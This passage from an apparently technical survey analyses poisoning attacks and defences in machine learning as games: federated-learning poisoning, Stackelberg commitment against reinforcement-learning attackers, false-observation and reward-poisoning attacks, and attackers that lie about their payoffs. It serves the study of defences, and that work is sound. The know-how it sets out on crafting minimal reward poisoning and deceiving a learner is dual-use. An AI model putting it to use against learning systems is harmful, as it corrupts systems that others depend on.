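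A bigger limitation is that the algorithm must be given the damage that poison does at each distance. Ou and Samavi, who acknowledge this limitation, estimated the damage from their experiments with fixed filters on the same data. A defender with a wrong estimate can lose much more than it expects. If the damage from near poison in the example were 4 instead of 2, the mix with p = 0.75 would lose up to 6.25. The best mix would use each filter half the time and lose 5.5.

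### Keeping the draw secret

Mixing helps only if the attacker places its poison without seeing which filter the defender has drawn. Even if the attacker knows that the strict filter has probability 0.75, it cannot push the expected loss above 4.25. But if it sees the draw first, it can use near poison against the strict filter and far poison against the loose one. The same mix then loses 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.75 on average. The defender then does best to use the strict filter every time, which brings the lowest loss it can guarantee back to 5.

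*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds the same problem in attacks on models that are already trained, where the attacker uses a substitute for the real model to design its inputs. In the equilibrium of one of its games, the defender uses a model without special protection 11.73% of the time. A defender that openly sticks to one model loses the benefit of being unpredictable.

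Secrecy is also hard to maintain when the two sides interact repeatedly. In *StratFL*, the attacker uses the shared model the server sends out each round to update its beliefs about the server's choices. A defender that draws one filter and keeps it for many rounds may therefore reveal it. Drawing a new filter each round makes the attacker's past observations less useful.

### When costs decide the equilibrium

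Some simultaneous games don't require the defender to randomise. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026), the server gives each device's update a weight that falls steadily as the device poisons more. In simplified form, an attacker that poisons with strength ρ gains ρ(k − λρ), where k reflects the weight of an honest device and λ is the strength of detection, so its best choice is ρ = k/(2λ). In equilibrium the server sets λ as high as it can, which limits the poisoning but does not stop it. For example, if k and λ are both 1, each attacker poisons at half strength.

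The costs of attacking and defending matter more in *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026). Vehicles exchange safety messages about their position and speed, and jointly train a classifier to spot false ones. The attacker alters 10% of the genuine messages on the vehicles it controls, replacing selected values with extreme ones typical of false messages but keeping the label "genuine". The classifier then learns to accept false messages with those values. The defence looks for messages labelled genuine that resemble false ones, then relabels or removes them. In simulations, it kept the attack's success rate low without reducing accuracy on unaltered messages.

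In the game, the attacker decides whether to attack and the defender decides whether to defend. The attacker gains the attack's success rate minus the cost of attacking. The defender loses that success rate plus the cost of any defence. For illustration, suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% of the time with it. The costs then determine the equilibrium:

| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibrium |
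|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Any | No attack, no defence |
| Below 0.8 | Above 0.6 | Attack, no defence |
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.6 | Attack and defence |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | Below 0.6 | Both sides randomise |

In the last case, the attacker attacks with probability

cost of defending / reduction in success rate,

and the defender defends with probability

(undefended success rate − cost of attacking) / reduction in success rate.

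If attacking costs 0.5 and defending costs 0.15, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time and the defender defends half the time. The defender loses 0.2 on average and the attacker breaks even. Halving the cost of defence would halve the frequency of attacks but would not make the defender defend more often, because each side chooses its probabilities to leave the other indifferent between its options.

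Like Row's equilibrium strategy when poisoning had a cost, this mix does not give the best guarantee. If the attacker always attacks, the defender's average loss rises to 0.575, whereas always defending would limit it to 0.35. The filter game does not have this problem because it is zero-sum.

In Sagduyu and colleagues' model, the defence can make attacks less frequent or less successful, but it doesn't shift the game towards equilibria without attacks, as they conclude it does. Attacks stop completely only when attacking an undefended network would leave the attacker worse off, and the defence doesn't change that threshold. If nobody attacked, the defender would have no reason to keep using the defence, and attacking would become worthwhile again.

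The attacker in this game also has only one kind of attack, so it can choose whether to attack but not how. One of the defence's warning signs is a group of nearly identical messages, which appears because the attack writes the same values into many of them. An attacker that knew this could vary the values slightly. If more attacks then succeeded against the defence, the thresholds in the table would change.

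Choosing at the same time can also leave the defender worse off than moving first. With the numbers above, a defender that could credibly commit to defending slightly more than half the time would make attacking unprofitable. The defender's expected loss would fall from 0.2 to about 0.075. This is one reason to consider committed defences such as the one McMahan and colleagues developed.

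## Committing to a policy before the attacker moves

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that maximises its utility, given that the follower will see the commitment and choose its best response. In the defences below, the learner is the leader and the attacker is the follower. This order suits agents that have finished training, because an attacker can often study a policy before attacking it.

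### What a commitment gains

In the following game, the learner's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Learner plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the learner plays U, which gives it 1 more than D whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best response to U is L, so the learner gets 2. If the learner commits to D instead, the attacker prefers R and the learner gets 3.

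The commitment has to be binding, because once the attacker has played R, the learner would rather switch to U and get 4. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, discusses the same game with the learner's payoffs lowered by 1, and points out that merely announcing D achieves nothing. The attacker would expect the learner to switch to U, so it would play L anyway.

The learner can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, with the attacker seeing the probabilities but not the action drawn. If the learner plays D with probability p, the attacker gets 1 − p from L and p from R, so the attacker plays R when p is above one half. The learner then gets 4 − p, so it can get almost 3.5 by playing D just over half the time.

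Conitzer also describes a fast way to find the best commitment. For each attacker action, a linear program considers the mixes to which that action is a best response and finds the one with the highest payoff for the learner. In this game, the best mix that leads to L is always playing U, with a payoff of 2, and the best that leads to R is an even mix, with a payoff of 3.5. The learner commits to the even mix because its payoff is higher. Conitzer knew of no comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game.

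If the learner mixes evenly, the attacker is indifferent between L and R, but the learner gets 3.5 if the attacker picks R and only 1.5 if it picks L. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one assumes that it breaks them against the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that mixed commitments typically depend on this assumption. If the players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a single action or a mix to which the follower has another response that is equally good for it but worse for the leader.

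Moving slightly away from the tie helps only against an attacker that never makes mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) considers attackers that are more likely to choose better attacks but sometimes choose worse ones. In the usual model, the attacker chooses each attack with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the attacker's payoff and λ measures how reliably it picks the best option. If λ is 5, a learner that plays D 51% of the time earns about 2.5, because the attacker plays L nearly half the time. The learner's best policy is to play D about 79% of the time, which earns about 3.1.

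### Whether either side wants to deviate

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, define the best defence as a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner picks the policy that earns it the most, assuming that the attacker will make its best response and, if several are equally good, will choose the one that is worst for the learner. McMahan, Wu and colleagues argue that this solution is robust because neither side would benefit from deviating from it.

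In the game above, this is true of the attacker but not of the learner. Once the attacker has chosen R, the learner gains 1 by switching from D to U. The claim holds for the learner only if deviating means openly committing to another policy and letting the attacker respond to it.

McMahan and colleagues also state that the defence earns at least the game's optimal value against any attack, but that fails here too. An attacker with different payoffs might respond to D with L, and the learner would get 1, although U would have guaranteed it 2.

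Both claims hold when the attacker is purely hostile, meaning its gain is always the learner's loss. Conitzer notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the best strategies to commit to are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies, so being able to commit neither helps nor hurts.

### The attacker's problem

In the framework of McMahan and colleagues, the attacker can interfere at four points in each time step. It can change the state, then what the learner observes, then the learner's action, and finally the reward.

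At each point, the attacker can make only certain permitted changes, such as replacing the real image with a similar-looking one. The attacker also has its own reward function. A hostile attacker gets the negative of the learner's reward, while one with a target policy might get 1 each time the learner picks the action that policy prescribes.

If the learner's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the learner as part of the environment and so faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which McMahan and colleagues call a meta-MDP. Its states record what has happened so far in the current time step, and its actions are the changes the attacker is allowed to make. One step for the learner becomes four for the attacker, so the attacker's discount factor is the fourth root of the learner's.

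An attacker can therefore use standard planning methods to find its best attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. If it knows neither in advance, it can run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and practise on the learner over many episodes. It is reasonable, then, to assume that a capable attacker will find its best response to a fixed policy.

The result is less informative about poisoning during training. A learner that is still training changes its behaviour in response to what it sees, so its policy maps whole histories to actions. McMahan and colleagues extend the meta-MDP to policies with finite memory, but the size of the meta-MDP then depends on the size of the policy written out in full. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so an attack on a long training run can still be very hard to plan.

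### Working backwards to a defence

McMahan and colleagues turn the attacker's problem into a game by letting the learner choose its action freely after it receives the observation. Each time step has five turns, one for the learner and four for the attacker. Because the players take turns, the learner can plan backward from the last step.

The procedure is simplest when the attacker can only replace actions. Suppose the learner picks action a in state s, and the attacker substitutes action b, which may be the same as a. For each a, the learner first works out which permitted substitutes are best for the attacker, counting the attacker's future rewards. The value of the state to the learner is then

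V(s) = maxₐ min_b [ r(s, b) + expected value of the next state ],

where r(s, b) is the learner's reward when b takes effect, and b ranges over the attacker's best responses to a.

In a game with one step and three actions, Fast earns the learner 10, Slow earns 6 and Stop earns 0. The attacker can turn Fast into Stop but cannot interfere with the other two. A learner that expects no attack picks Fast, and a hostile attacker reduces its reward to 0. The procedure values Fast at 0, Slow at 6 and Stop at 0, so the attack-aware learner picks Slow.

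The learner's choice can change with the attacker's aims. If the attacker gains something when Fast takes effect and nothing otherwise, it leaves Fast alone and the learner can safely earn 10. If the attacker is indifferent, leaving Fast alone and replacing it are both best responses. The formula uses the learner's lowest payoff across these responses, which occurs when the attacker replaces Fast, so the learner again picks Slow.

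Randomising doesn't help the learner here, because the attacker sees the action before deciding whether to replace it. It helped the defender in the data-filter game because the attacker there had to place its poison before seeing the draw.

In a longer game, the learner first finds the value of every state at the last step, for itself and for the attacker, then uses those values to solve the step before. McMahan and colleagues present this method as a way to find the best commitment against any attacker if the game has a fixed number of steps and the attacker cannot falsify observations. The method works against a hostile attacker, but a two-step game shows that it can miss the best commitment when the attacker has other aims.

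At the first step of this game, the attacker decides whether the learner goes to a good state or a bad one. In the good state, the learner gets 3 and the attacker gets 1. In the bad state, the learner chooses between two actions:

| Learner's choice in the bad state | Learner's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Without a commitment, the learner would accept in the bad state, because accepting gives it 1 and refusing gives it 0. The attacker expects this and sends it there, so the learner gets 1. If the learner commits in advance to refusing, the attacker gets nothing from the bad state, so it chooses the good one and the learner gets 3.

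The proof by McMahan and colleagues assumes that the learner cannot lose by improving its choice at a later step, but in this example the improvement changes what the attacker does earlier. The backward procedure therefore loses some of the advantage of commitment, which comes from binding the learner to an action it would later want to change.

### When the defence is hard to compute

If the attacker is purely hostile, the learner can use any method that finds a Nash equilibrium of the turn-based game. McMahan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time if the learner also sees the true state, the attacker cannot falsify it, and either rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot alter them. The resulting defence is a single rule for what to do in each state and requires no memory.

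Under the same conditions, the learner can find this defence by trial and error, with a polynomial amount of experience. It sees only the effects of the attacker's changes, so it needs an algorithm that relies on its own observations and rewards. It also needs a practice opponent that attacks well, because a real attacker would have little reason to reveal its best attacks while the learner was still preparing.

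Observation attacks make the problem much harder. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal defence against them is NP-hard. A fast method that worked in every case could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. The result holds even if both sides must base their actions only on the current step.

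The proof uses an attacker with no choices. Researchers already knew that planning well is NP-hard when an agent sees only a partial description of its state, for example when two rooms look the same. Any such problem becomes a defence problem if the attacker's only permitted report in each state is that partial description. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing the true state, and it would remain even if the learner knew exactly how the attacker behaved.

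One practical response is to plan for every state the learner might be in. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), by Sun and Zheng, describes a learner that keeps a list of the states consistent with its observations and actions so far. For each action, it finds the lowest estimated value across these states, then picks the action for which this value is highest.

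Suppose a robot in a corridor is told that it is in cell 5, but an attacker can shift reports by one cell. The robot could be in cell 4, 5 or 6. Moving forward is worth 6 in cell 4 and 8 in cell 5, but −10 in cell 6, which is next to a drop. Waiting is worth 1 everywhere. An ordinary learner trusts the report and moves forward, while the pessimistic learner waits. But if the robot knows that it was in cell 3 or 4 a moment ago and has since moved forward one cell, it cannot be in cell 6. The worst case for moving forward is then 6, so the pessimistic learner also moves forward.

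The method applies this pessimism twice, when the learner updates its value estimates in training and when it chooses actions afterwards. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested which of the two provides the protection. They trained one learner with the full method and another on the same kind of attacked experience but with ordinary value updates. They then ran each set of value estimates twice, once with the pessimistic rule for choosing actions and once with the ordinary rule, which assumes the report is correct.

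On two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from choosing actions pessimistically after training. Pessimistic value updates added a smaller gain on one grid and no measurable gain on the other. The learner that trained under attack but then used ordinary value updates and trusted the reports it received did about as well as standard Q-learning. The learner therefore needs extra computation after training too, because it has to search the list of possible states at every decision.

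On the simpler grid, Venkatesh and colleagues also found the pessimistic rule overly cautious when nobody attacked, because the list of possible states rarely shrank to one. Guarding against the worst case moves the learner away from the behaviour that would be best in the original environment. The learners in this study used the true states when updating their value estimates, so the results do not cover a learner whose training records contain the false observations.

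### A grid with a safe route

McMahan and colleagues tested their attacks and defence on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has 20 moves to reach the goal at the bottom right. It earns 1 for entering the goal and 1 for each further move it spends there, and it loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the agent can earn at most 3. The attacker can interfere only in two regions, towards the top right and the bottom left.

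| Policy | Attack | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3 |
| Original | False observations | −100 |
| Original | Moving the agent | 0 |
| Original | Replacing actions | −160 |
| Defence | Strongest possible | 3 |

The original route passes through the top-right region, and each attack stops the agent from reaching the goal. False observations cause it to step into lava, while replacing its actions forces it into the lava. Moving the agent does less damage, because the agent immediately walks out of any lava it lands in.

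The defence takes a route between the two regions and never enters a cell where the attacker can act. It still earns 3 because a safe route of the same length exists. Without lava, the grid would have 48,620 routes of 18 moves, so the agent has many to choose from. The safe route is optimal even when there is no attacker, so the learner loses no reward by taking it.

On a slightly different map, the defence could have greatly reduced the agent's reward. If the shortest safe route had taken 20 moves, the agent would have received a reward of 1, and with a 22-move route it would have run out of time. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the best defence may be of little use against an attacker with too much power, and they recommend better detection to restrict what the attacker can do unnoticed. Their experiment shows that the procedure can find a safe route on one map, but not how often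 such routes exist.

### Received rewards and true rewards

In this framework, the learner's payoff is the reward it receives, including any change the attacker has made. This makes sense if the attacker takes something of real value, such as part of a payment, but less so if the attacker only falsifies a measurement.

Suppose action A earns 5, but an attacker can make the learner see 0. Action B earns 2, and the attacker cannot alter that figure. The optimal defence in this framework is B, because a received reward of 2 is better than 0. But if the attacker changes only what the learner sees, A would still have earned 5. The learner has given up 3 in true reward to avoid seeing a low one, and the attacker's ability to falsify A's reward was enough to steer the learner away from the better action.

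The reward-poisoning attacks described earlier also leave the true rewards unchanged, so guaranteeing a value for the rewards an agent receives does not guarantee one for the true rewards, which Banihashem and colleagues use as their standard.

### Several learners

McMahan and colleagues extend their results to several learners by treating them as a single player whose action is the combination of all their actions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of learners, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of combinations may still be slow.

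Treating the learners as a single player also assumes that they share a payoff. If they have different rewards, as Row and Column did in the first example, they would have to agree on what to maximise. Even then, their best joint response to the attacker might not be an equilibrium among them, because one learner could gain by abandoning it.

McMahan and colleagues also point out that the learners may need to correlate their actions. Suppose an attacker blocks one of two doors and hides which. Two learners earn 1 if they both choose the open door and 0 otherwise. If they both follow a shared coin flip, they succeed half the time, whichever door the attacker blocks. If each flips a separate coin, they choose the same door half the time, and that door is open half the time, so they succeed a quarter of the time. No other way of choosing separately guarantees a higher success rate.

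Conitzer likewise notes that the best commitment may require correlation when a game has three or more players. To correlate their actions, the learners need a shared source of randomness that the attacker cannot read or alter. If they rely on messages to share it, the attacker can target those messages too. The learners don't need correlation when a fixed joint action is optimal, as in the backward procedure against a hostile attacker, but they must still agree on that action beforehand.

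### False beliefs about the attacker

McMahan and colleagues warn that an attacker could lie about its method to trick the learner into choosing a policy that benefits the attacker. They therefore want the learner to prepare for the worst possible attack instead of a particular one. But unless the attacker is purely hostile, their definition considers only attacks that are best for the attacker. The learner needs to know the attacker's payoffs to identify these attacks, and the attacker can lie about its payoffs too.

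*Inception* describes such a lie. The learner knows its own payoffs but has only a false account of the attacker's, perhaps from planted news stories. The paper's example has these true payoffs, with the learner's listed first:

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Learner plays D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the learner plays D and the attacker gets 0. The attacker therefore pretends to prefer R. It reports its true payoffs for L but claims that R gives it 5.1 if the learner plays U and 0.1 if the learner plays D. R now appears dominant, so the learner expects R and plays U. The attacker then plays L and gets 5, while the learner gets 0. Committing first would not have helped the learner, because U also looks like the best commitment against an attacker that always plays R.

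To design the lie, the attacker considers each of its own actions. It works out how the learner would respond if it expected that action, and the most the attacker could then earn by playing any action it liked. Pretending to prefer L would lead the learner to play D and earn the attacker nothing, while pretending to prefer R earns it 5. In a game with many steps, the attacker repeats this calculation backwards from the last step, which takes polynomial time. The method covers only lies that make one course of action look dominant, but for these to work, the learner only has to expect that a rational attacker will play a dominant strategy.

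The attacker doesn't change the learner's rewards, so limits on reward poisoning offer no protection. Repeated play might, because a learner that keeps seeing L has reason to doubt that the attacker prefers R. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, uses "inception" for a different attack, which alters training data so that a hidden trigger later produces the attacker's chosen behaviour.

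A learner could ignore what the attacker claims and infer the attacker's payoffs from its responses to different commitments. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that a follower can exploit this too, by consistently acting as if it had different payoffs. They prove that the follower can induce an outcome this way exactly when it gives the leader at least the value the leader can guarantee itself. The follower can also compute suitable false payoffs in polynomial time.

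In the game at the start of this section, the learner commits to a nearly even mix of U and D against an honest attacker, which gives the learner about 3.5 and the attacker about 0.5. If the attacker instead responds to every commitment with L, the learner concludes that L is dominant and commits to U. The attacker then gets 1 and the learner gets 2, the most it can guarantee itself.

The learner loses no more than that because the attacker has to keep up the pretence by playing L, as the learner expects, though not for the reason the learner believes. In the inception example, the attacker drops the pretence when it acts, and the learner gets 0 when it could have guaranteed itself 0.5.

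*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies a leader that expects some deception. The leader commits in advance to a strategy for each follower type it might identify, and the follower then decides which type to imitate. The leader can therefore account for the follower's incentive to lie when choosing these strategies, but it needs a list of the types it might face.

A learner can also ignore the attacker's payoffs and maximise its own guaranteed payoff. In the inception game, it would play U and D with equal probability and get 0.5 whatever the attacker did. The attacker would respond with L and get 2.5. If the learner knew the attacker's true payoffs, it could commit to playing D 99% of the time. The attacker would still prefer L, and the learner would get 0.99.

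## Working back from poisoned rewards to the true ones

If an attacker could have changed the rewards in any way, a learner that sees only the poisoned rewards cannot guarantee how well any policy will do under the true ones. Banihashem and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that gets its target policy adopted. The learner works out every set of true rewards that such an attacker could have turned into the ones it sees, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case score across those sets.

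The learner trains offline on a model of its environment whose transition probabilities are correct but whose rewards may be false. The attacker knows the true model and has no budget limit.

### The smallest change that works

A policy's score is its average reward per step, with later steps counting for less. If R is the true reward function and R̂ the poisoned one, the attacker solves this problem:

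minimise ‖R̂ − R‖₂, subject to: under R̂, the target policy scores at least ε more than every other deterministic policy.

Here ‖R̂ − R‖₂ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards, and ε is the margin by which the attacker wants its target policy to outperform every other policy. The problem is easy to solve because the attacker only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state. A target that beats all of those also beats the rest. A solution always exists if every policy visits every state, which Banihashem and colleagues assume. Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze (2020) had found in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* that attackers of this kind can teach a learner any target policy under mild conditions.

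Suppose there is one state and two actions, with true rewards of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The attacker wants the learner to prefer the first action by a margin of 0.2, so it has to shift the difference between the rewards by 1.2. Raising the first reward by 1.2 would be a change of size 1.2. Raising the first by 0.6 and lowering the second by 0.6 has a size of only about 0.85, because squaring penalises one large change more than two smaller ones. The learner therefore sees rewards of 0.6 and 0.4.

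### Which true rewards are plausible

The attacker stops as soon as its target is ahead by ε, so any action it had to push down ends up exactly ε behind. In the example, action 2 is 0.2 behind. A learner that knows the margin is 0.2 can conclude that the true rewards were

(0.6 − α, 0.4 + α) for some α ≥ 0.

The true value of α is 0.6, but the learner has no way to tell. If α is 0, nobody changed anything.

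If the learner plays action 1 with probability p, its true reward is 0.4 + 0.2p + α(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, a large α can make this arbitrarily low. When p is one half or less, the worst case is α = 0, which gives 0.4 + 0.2p. The best choice is therefore p = 0.5, which guarantees a reward of 0.5. With the true rewards of 0 and 1, the learner earns exactly 0.5. Optimising for the poisoned rewards would have earned 0, and the optimum is 1.

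With several states, changing a policy in one state also changes how often the learner visits the others, so the attacker spreads its changes more widely. Let ψ† list how often the target policy takes each action in each state, again with later steps counting for less. Let ψ(s,a) be the same list for a policy that departs from the target only by taking action a in state s. Call a departure suspect if it scores exactly ε less than the target under the poisoned rewards. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the plausible true reward functions are exactly those of the form

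R = R̂ + Σ α(s,a) · [ψ(s,a) − ψ†], with every α(s,a) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the suspect departures.

A policy's score is the dot product of its own list, ψ, with the rewards. If ψ · [ψ(s,a) − ψ†] is negative for some suspect departure, a large α(s,a) can make the policy's true score arbitrarily low. If none of these products is negative, the true score is at least the poisoned one. The learner therefore solves a linear program:

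maximise ψ · R̂, subject to ψ · [ψ(s,a) − ψ†] ≥ 0 for every suspect departure,

where ψ must also be a list that some policy can produce, a condition that linear equations and inequalities can express. In each state, the learner then takes actions in proportion to their entries in ψ. In the one-state example, ψ† is (1, 0) and the only departure has the list (0, 1), so the constraint requires the learner to play action 2 at least as often as action 1.

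The defence's true score is guaranteed to be at least its poisoned score, which the learner can calculate without knowing the true rewards. No other policy has a better worst case. Computing the defence policy for a chain of 100 states took under two seconds on a laptop.

*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates the defence as a minimax problem. The learner is in effect playing a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent that picks the true rewards from the plausible set. At equilibrium in the example, the opponent chooses α = 0.1, which makes both true rewards 0.5, and the learner plays an even mix. The real attacker instead wants its target policy adopted with as little change as possible, and the game does not include the attacker's choice of margin.

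### False alarms and the assumed margin

A learner is unlikely to know the margin, but it may be willing to assume an upper limit. Let ε_D be this limit, and let ε̂ be the smallest gap the learner sees between the target policy and any single departure from it. If an attacker changed the rewards, ε̂ equals the true margin, so the learner can read the margin off the data. The limit matters only for deciding whether to suspect an attack at all:

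- If ε̂ is at most ε_D, the learner treats the rewards as possibly poisoned and runs the linear program with ε = ε̂.
- If ε̂ is above ε_D, the learner concludes that the rewards are genuine, because an attacker with a margin of ε_D or less would have stopped sooner. It then plays the policy that looks best.

In the example, a learner that assumes a margin of at most 0.1 sees a gap of 0.2, decides that nobody has tampered with the rewards, and plays action 1. It earns 0, the same as it would with no defence. If there is an attack, setting the limit too high does no harm, because the learner ends up with the same policy as if it had known the margin.

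The defence hurts the learner when there is no attack. If 0.6 and 0.4 are the genuine rewards, playing action 1 earns 0.6, but the defence still mixes evenly and earns 0.5, so the learner loses 0.1 to a false alarm. With one state, the defence always mixes evenly between the best-looking action and all the suspect ones, so the loss from a false alarm is smaller than the largest gap between their rewards, and therefore smaller than ε_D.

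Whether the defence is worth using depends on how likely an attack is, which the worst-case approach ignores. Suppose the learner knows that the true rewards are either (0.6, 0.4) or (0, 1). Compared with trusting the observed rewards, the defence loses 0.1 in the first case and gains 0.5 in the second, so trusting them is better on average only if the probability that they are genuine is above 5/6. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that such prior knowledge could improve the defence by ruling out implausible rewards, but they did not model it.

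### When the defence beats obeying

The guarantee applies to the defence's own score and does not ensure that the defence will do better than the target policy. In the 2021 version of their paper, Banihashem and colleagues compared the two by measuring the attack's influence on each, which is the optimal policy's true score minus that policy's true score. In the example, the influence is 1 if the learner follows the target policy and 0.5 if it uses the defence.

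Their bounds on the defence's influence require a condition on every suspect departure:

ψ_D · [ψ(s,a) − ψ†] ≥ ψ† · [ψ(s,a) − ψ†],

where ψ_D is the defence's list. In words, if the true rewards differ from the poisoned ones in any of the suspect directions, the defence must gain at least as much from the difference as the target policy does.

The condition always holds when actions have no effect on which state comes next. In that case, if there are n states, the defence's influence is at most the larger of

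nε and ½ × (influence of obeying) + (n − ½)ε.

In the one-state example, the limit is 0.6 and the actual figure is 0.5. If the attack's damage is large compared with the margin, the defence removes roughly half of that damage or more. Banihashem and colleagues prove that no other defence can improve on the factor of one half in general.

The condition also holds when actions have a small enough effect on later states. It is enough that no single departure from the target changes the share of time spent in any state by more than the square of the smallest share that any policy spends in any state. With ten states, that smallest share is at most 0.1, so the permitted change is at most one percentage point. Few interesting problems are likely to meet this requirement, though the condition may still hold in some that don't.

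If the condition fails for even one suspect departure, the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some plausible true rewards. Suppose that for one suspect departure, the product is 0.02 for the target policy and 0.01 for the defence. If α is 100 for that departure and 0 for the others, the target's true score is 2 above its poisoned score and the defence's is only 1 above. The guarantee still holds because the defence's true score is above its poisoned score, but the target gains more. The condition can fail only when there are at least two suspect departures. With only one, a target policy that satisfied the linear program's constraint would be the program's solution, so the learner would adopt it. With two, guarding against one possible change to the rewards can leave the learner worse off if the attacker made the other.

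### Knowing what the attacker minimises

All of this assumes the learner knows how the attacker measures the size of its changes. Suppose the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead of the Euclidean distance. Turning true rewards of (0, 1) into (0.6, 0.4) then has the same size, 1.2, as raising only action 1's reward to get (1.2, 1). If the attacker chooses (1.2, 1), a learner that assumes Euclidean distance mixes evenly and believes it will earn at least 1.1, but it earns 0.5. A learner that knows the right measure plays only action 2, which guarantees 1, because action 1's true reward could be arbitrarily low.

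The right measure may depend on the setting. The attacker that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied is penalised for every change it makes while the learner trains, so splitting the change evenly would incur a large penalty.

Banihashem and colleagues worked out what the learner can achieve with different knowledge:

| What the learner knows about the attacker's measure | Is there always a guarantee? | Is the best defence easy to compute? |
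|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | – |
| It is the largest single change | No | No (NP-hard) |
| It is some p-norm with finite p | Yes | No (NP-hard) |
| It is the sum of the changes | Yes | Yes |
| It is the Euclidean distance | Yes | Yes |

The p-norms are a family of measures that includes the sum of the absolute changes (p = 1) and the Euclidean distance (p = 2). As p grows, the p-norm approaches the largest single absolute change.

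An attacker that cares only about the size of its largest change can also change other rewards by up to that amount, so the rewards the learner sees may reveal little about the true ones. Suppose the learner sees rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), where action 1 is the target and the margin is 1. The true rewards could have been (1 − x, x, −x, −x) for any positive x. The attacker had to move the first two by x, and it could raise the last two by x without increasing its largest change. The good action could equally have been action 3 or 4. Whatever mix the learner chooses, it plays at least one of actions 2, 3 and 4 less than half the time. If that one was the good action and x is large, the learner does extremely badly.

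For any finite p, the learner can fall back on never taking the target action. An attacker that changes rewards as little as possible has no reason to make the other actions look better than they are, so the true rewards of those actions are at least as high as the poisoned ones. In the original example, this policy plays action 2 and earns the optimal reward of 1. However, it guarantees only 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the even mix, and it loses 0.2 instead of 0.1 if the rewards are genuine.

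### Three small environments

Banihashem and colleagues tested the Euclidean version on three simulated tasks, two of them from earlier work by Rakhsha and colleagues. In each, an action fails 10% of the time and sends the agent to a random state. The scores below are calculated from the true rewards.

| Task | States | Actions | Target policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.34 |
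| Navigation | 9 | 2 | −0.26 | 0.45 |
| Grid | 18 | 4 | −1.75 | −0.70 |

In the chain, the agent moves left or right along four states with true rewards of −2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The best policy is to move back and forth between the two middle states. The attacker wants the agent to always go right, which leaves it in the negative-reward state at the right-hand end most of the time. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker raises the reward for going right in the last state from −0.5 to 0.19 and lowers the reward for going left in the third state from 0.5 to 0.07. It also makes smaller changes to the rewards for going right in the two middle states.

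The learner assumes a margin of at most 0.2. Its policy matches the target policy everywhere except in the third state, where it goes left 94% of the time. It scores 0.03 under both the true and the poisoned rewards, so the guarantee holds with equality here. The defence recovers about 59% of the score lost to the attack. The learner still goes right in the last state, where the optimal policy goes left.

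For the other two tasks, Banihashem and colleagues varied the true margin and the assumed limit from 0.1 to 0.9. The defence scored well above the target policy whenever the limit was at least as high as the true margin. When the limit was lower, the learner followed the target policy, as the theory predicts.

They also added random noise to the rewards in these two tasks, with a true margin of 0.1 and no upper limit on the assumed margin. In one test, they added the noise before the attack, so the attacker worked from slightly wrong rewards. In the other, they added it to the poisoned rewards before the learner saw them. On average over 100 runs, the defence did better than obeying the poisoned rewards at every noise level, but noise added after the attack lowered its performance more than noise added before.

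Noise can weaken the defence because the learner looks for alternatives that score exactly ε less than the attacker's target, and noise breaks the ties between them. Suppose the true rewards of three actions are (0, 0.7, 0.7) and the attacker turns them into (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The learner suspects both alternatives, plays each action a third of the time and earns about 0.47. If noise changes the poisoned rewards to (0.6, 0.41, 0.39), the learner suspects only action 2. It mixes evenly between actions 1 and 2 and earns 0.35, although it calculates a guarantee of about 0.5. Banihashem and colleagues tried treating gaps as tied if they were within 0.1 of each other, instead of 0.0001. This helped with noise but could lower the score without it, because the learner then suspected actions that the attacker had not touched. They left open how to choose the tolerance.

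These tasks are tiny, and the learner knew the transition probabilities exactly. The method does not yet handle environments that have too many states to list, or whose transition probabilities the learner must estimate.

### An attacker that knows the limit

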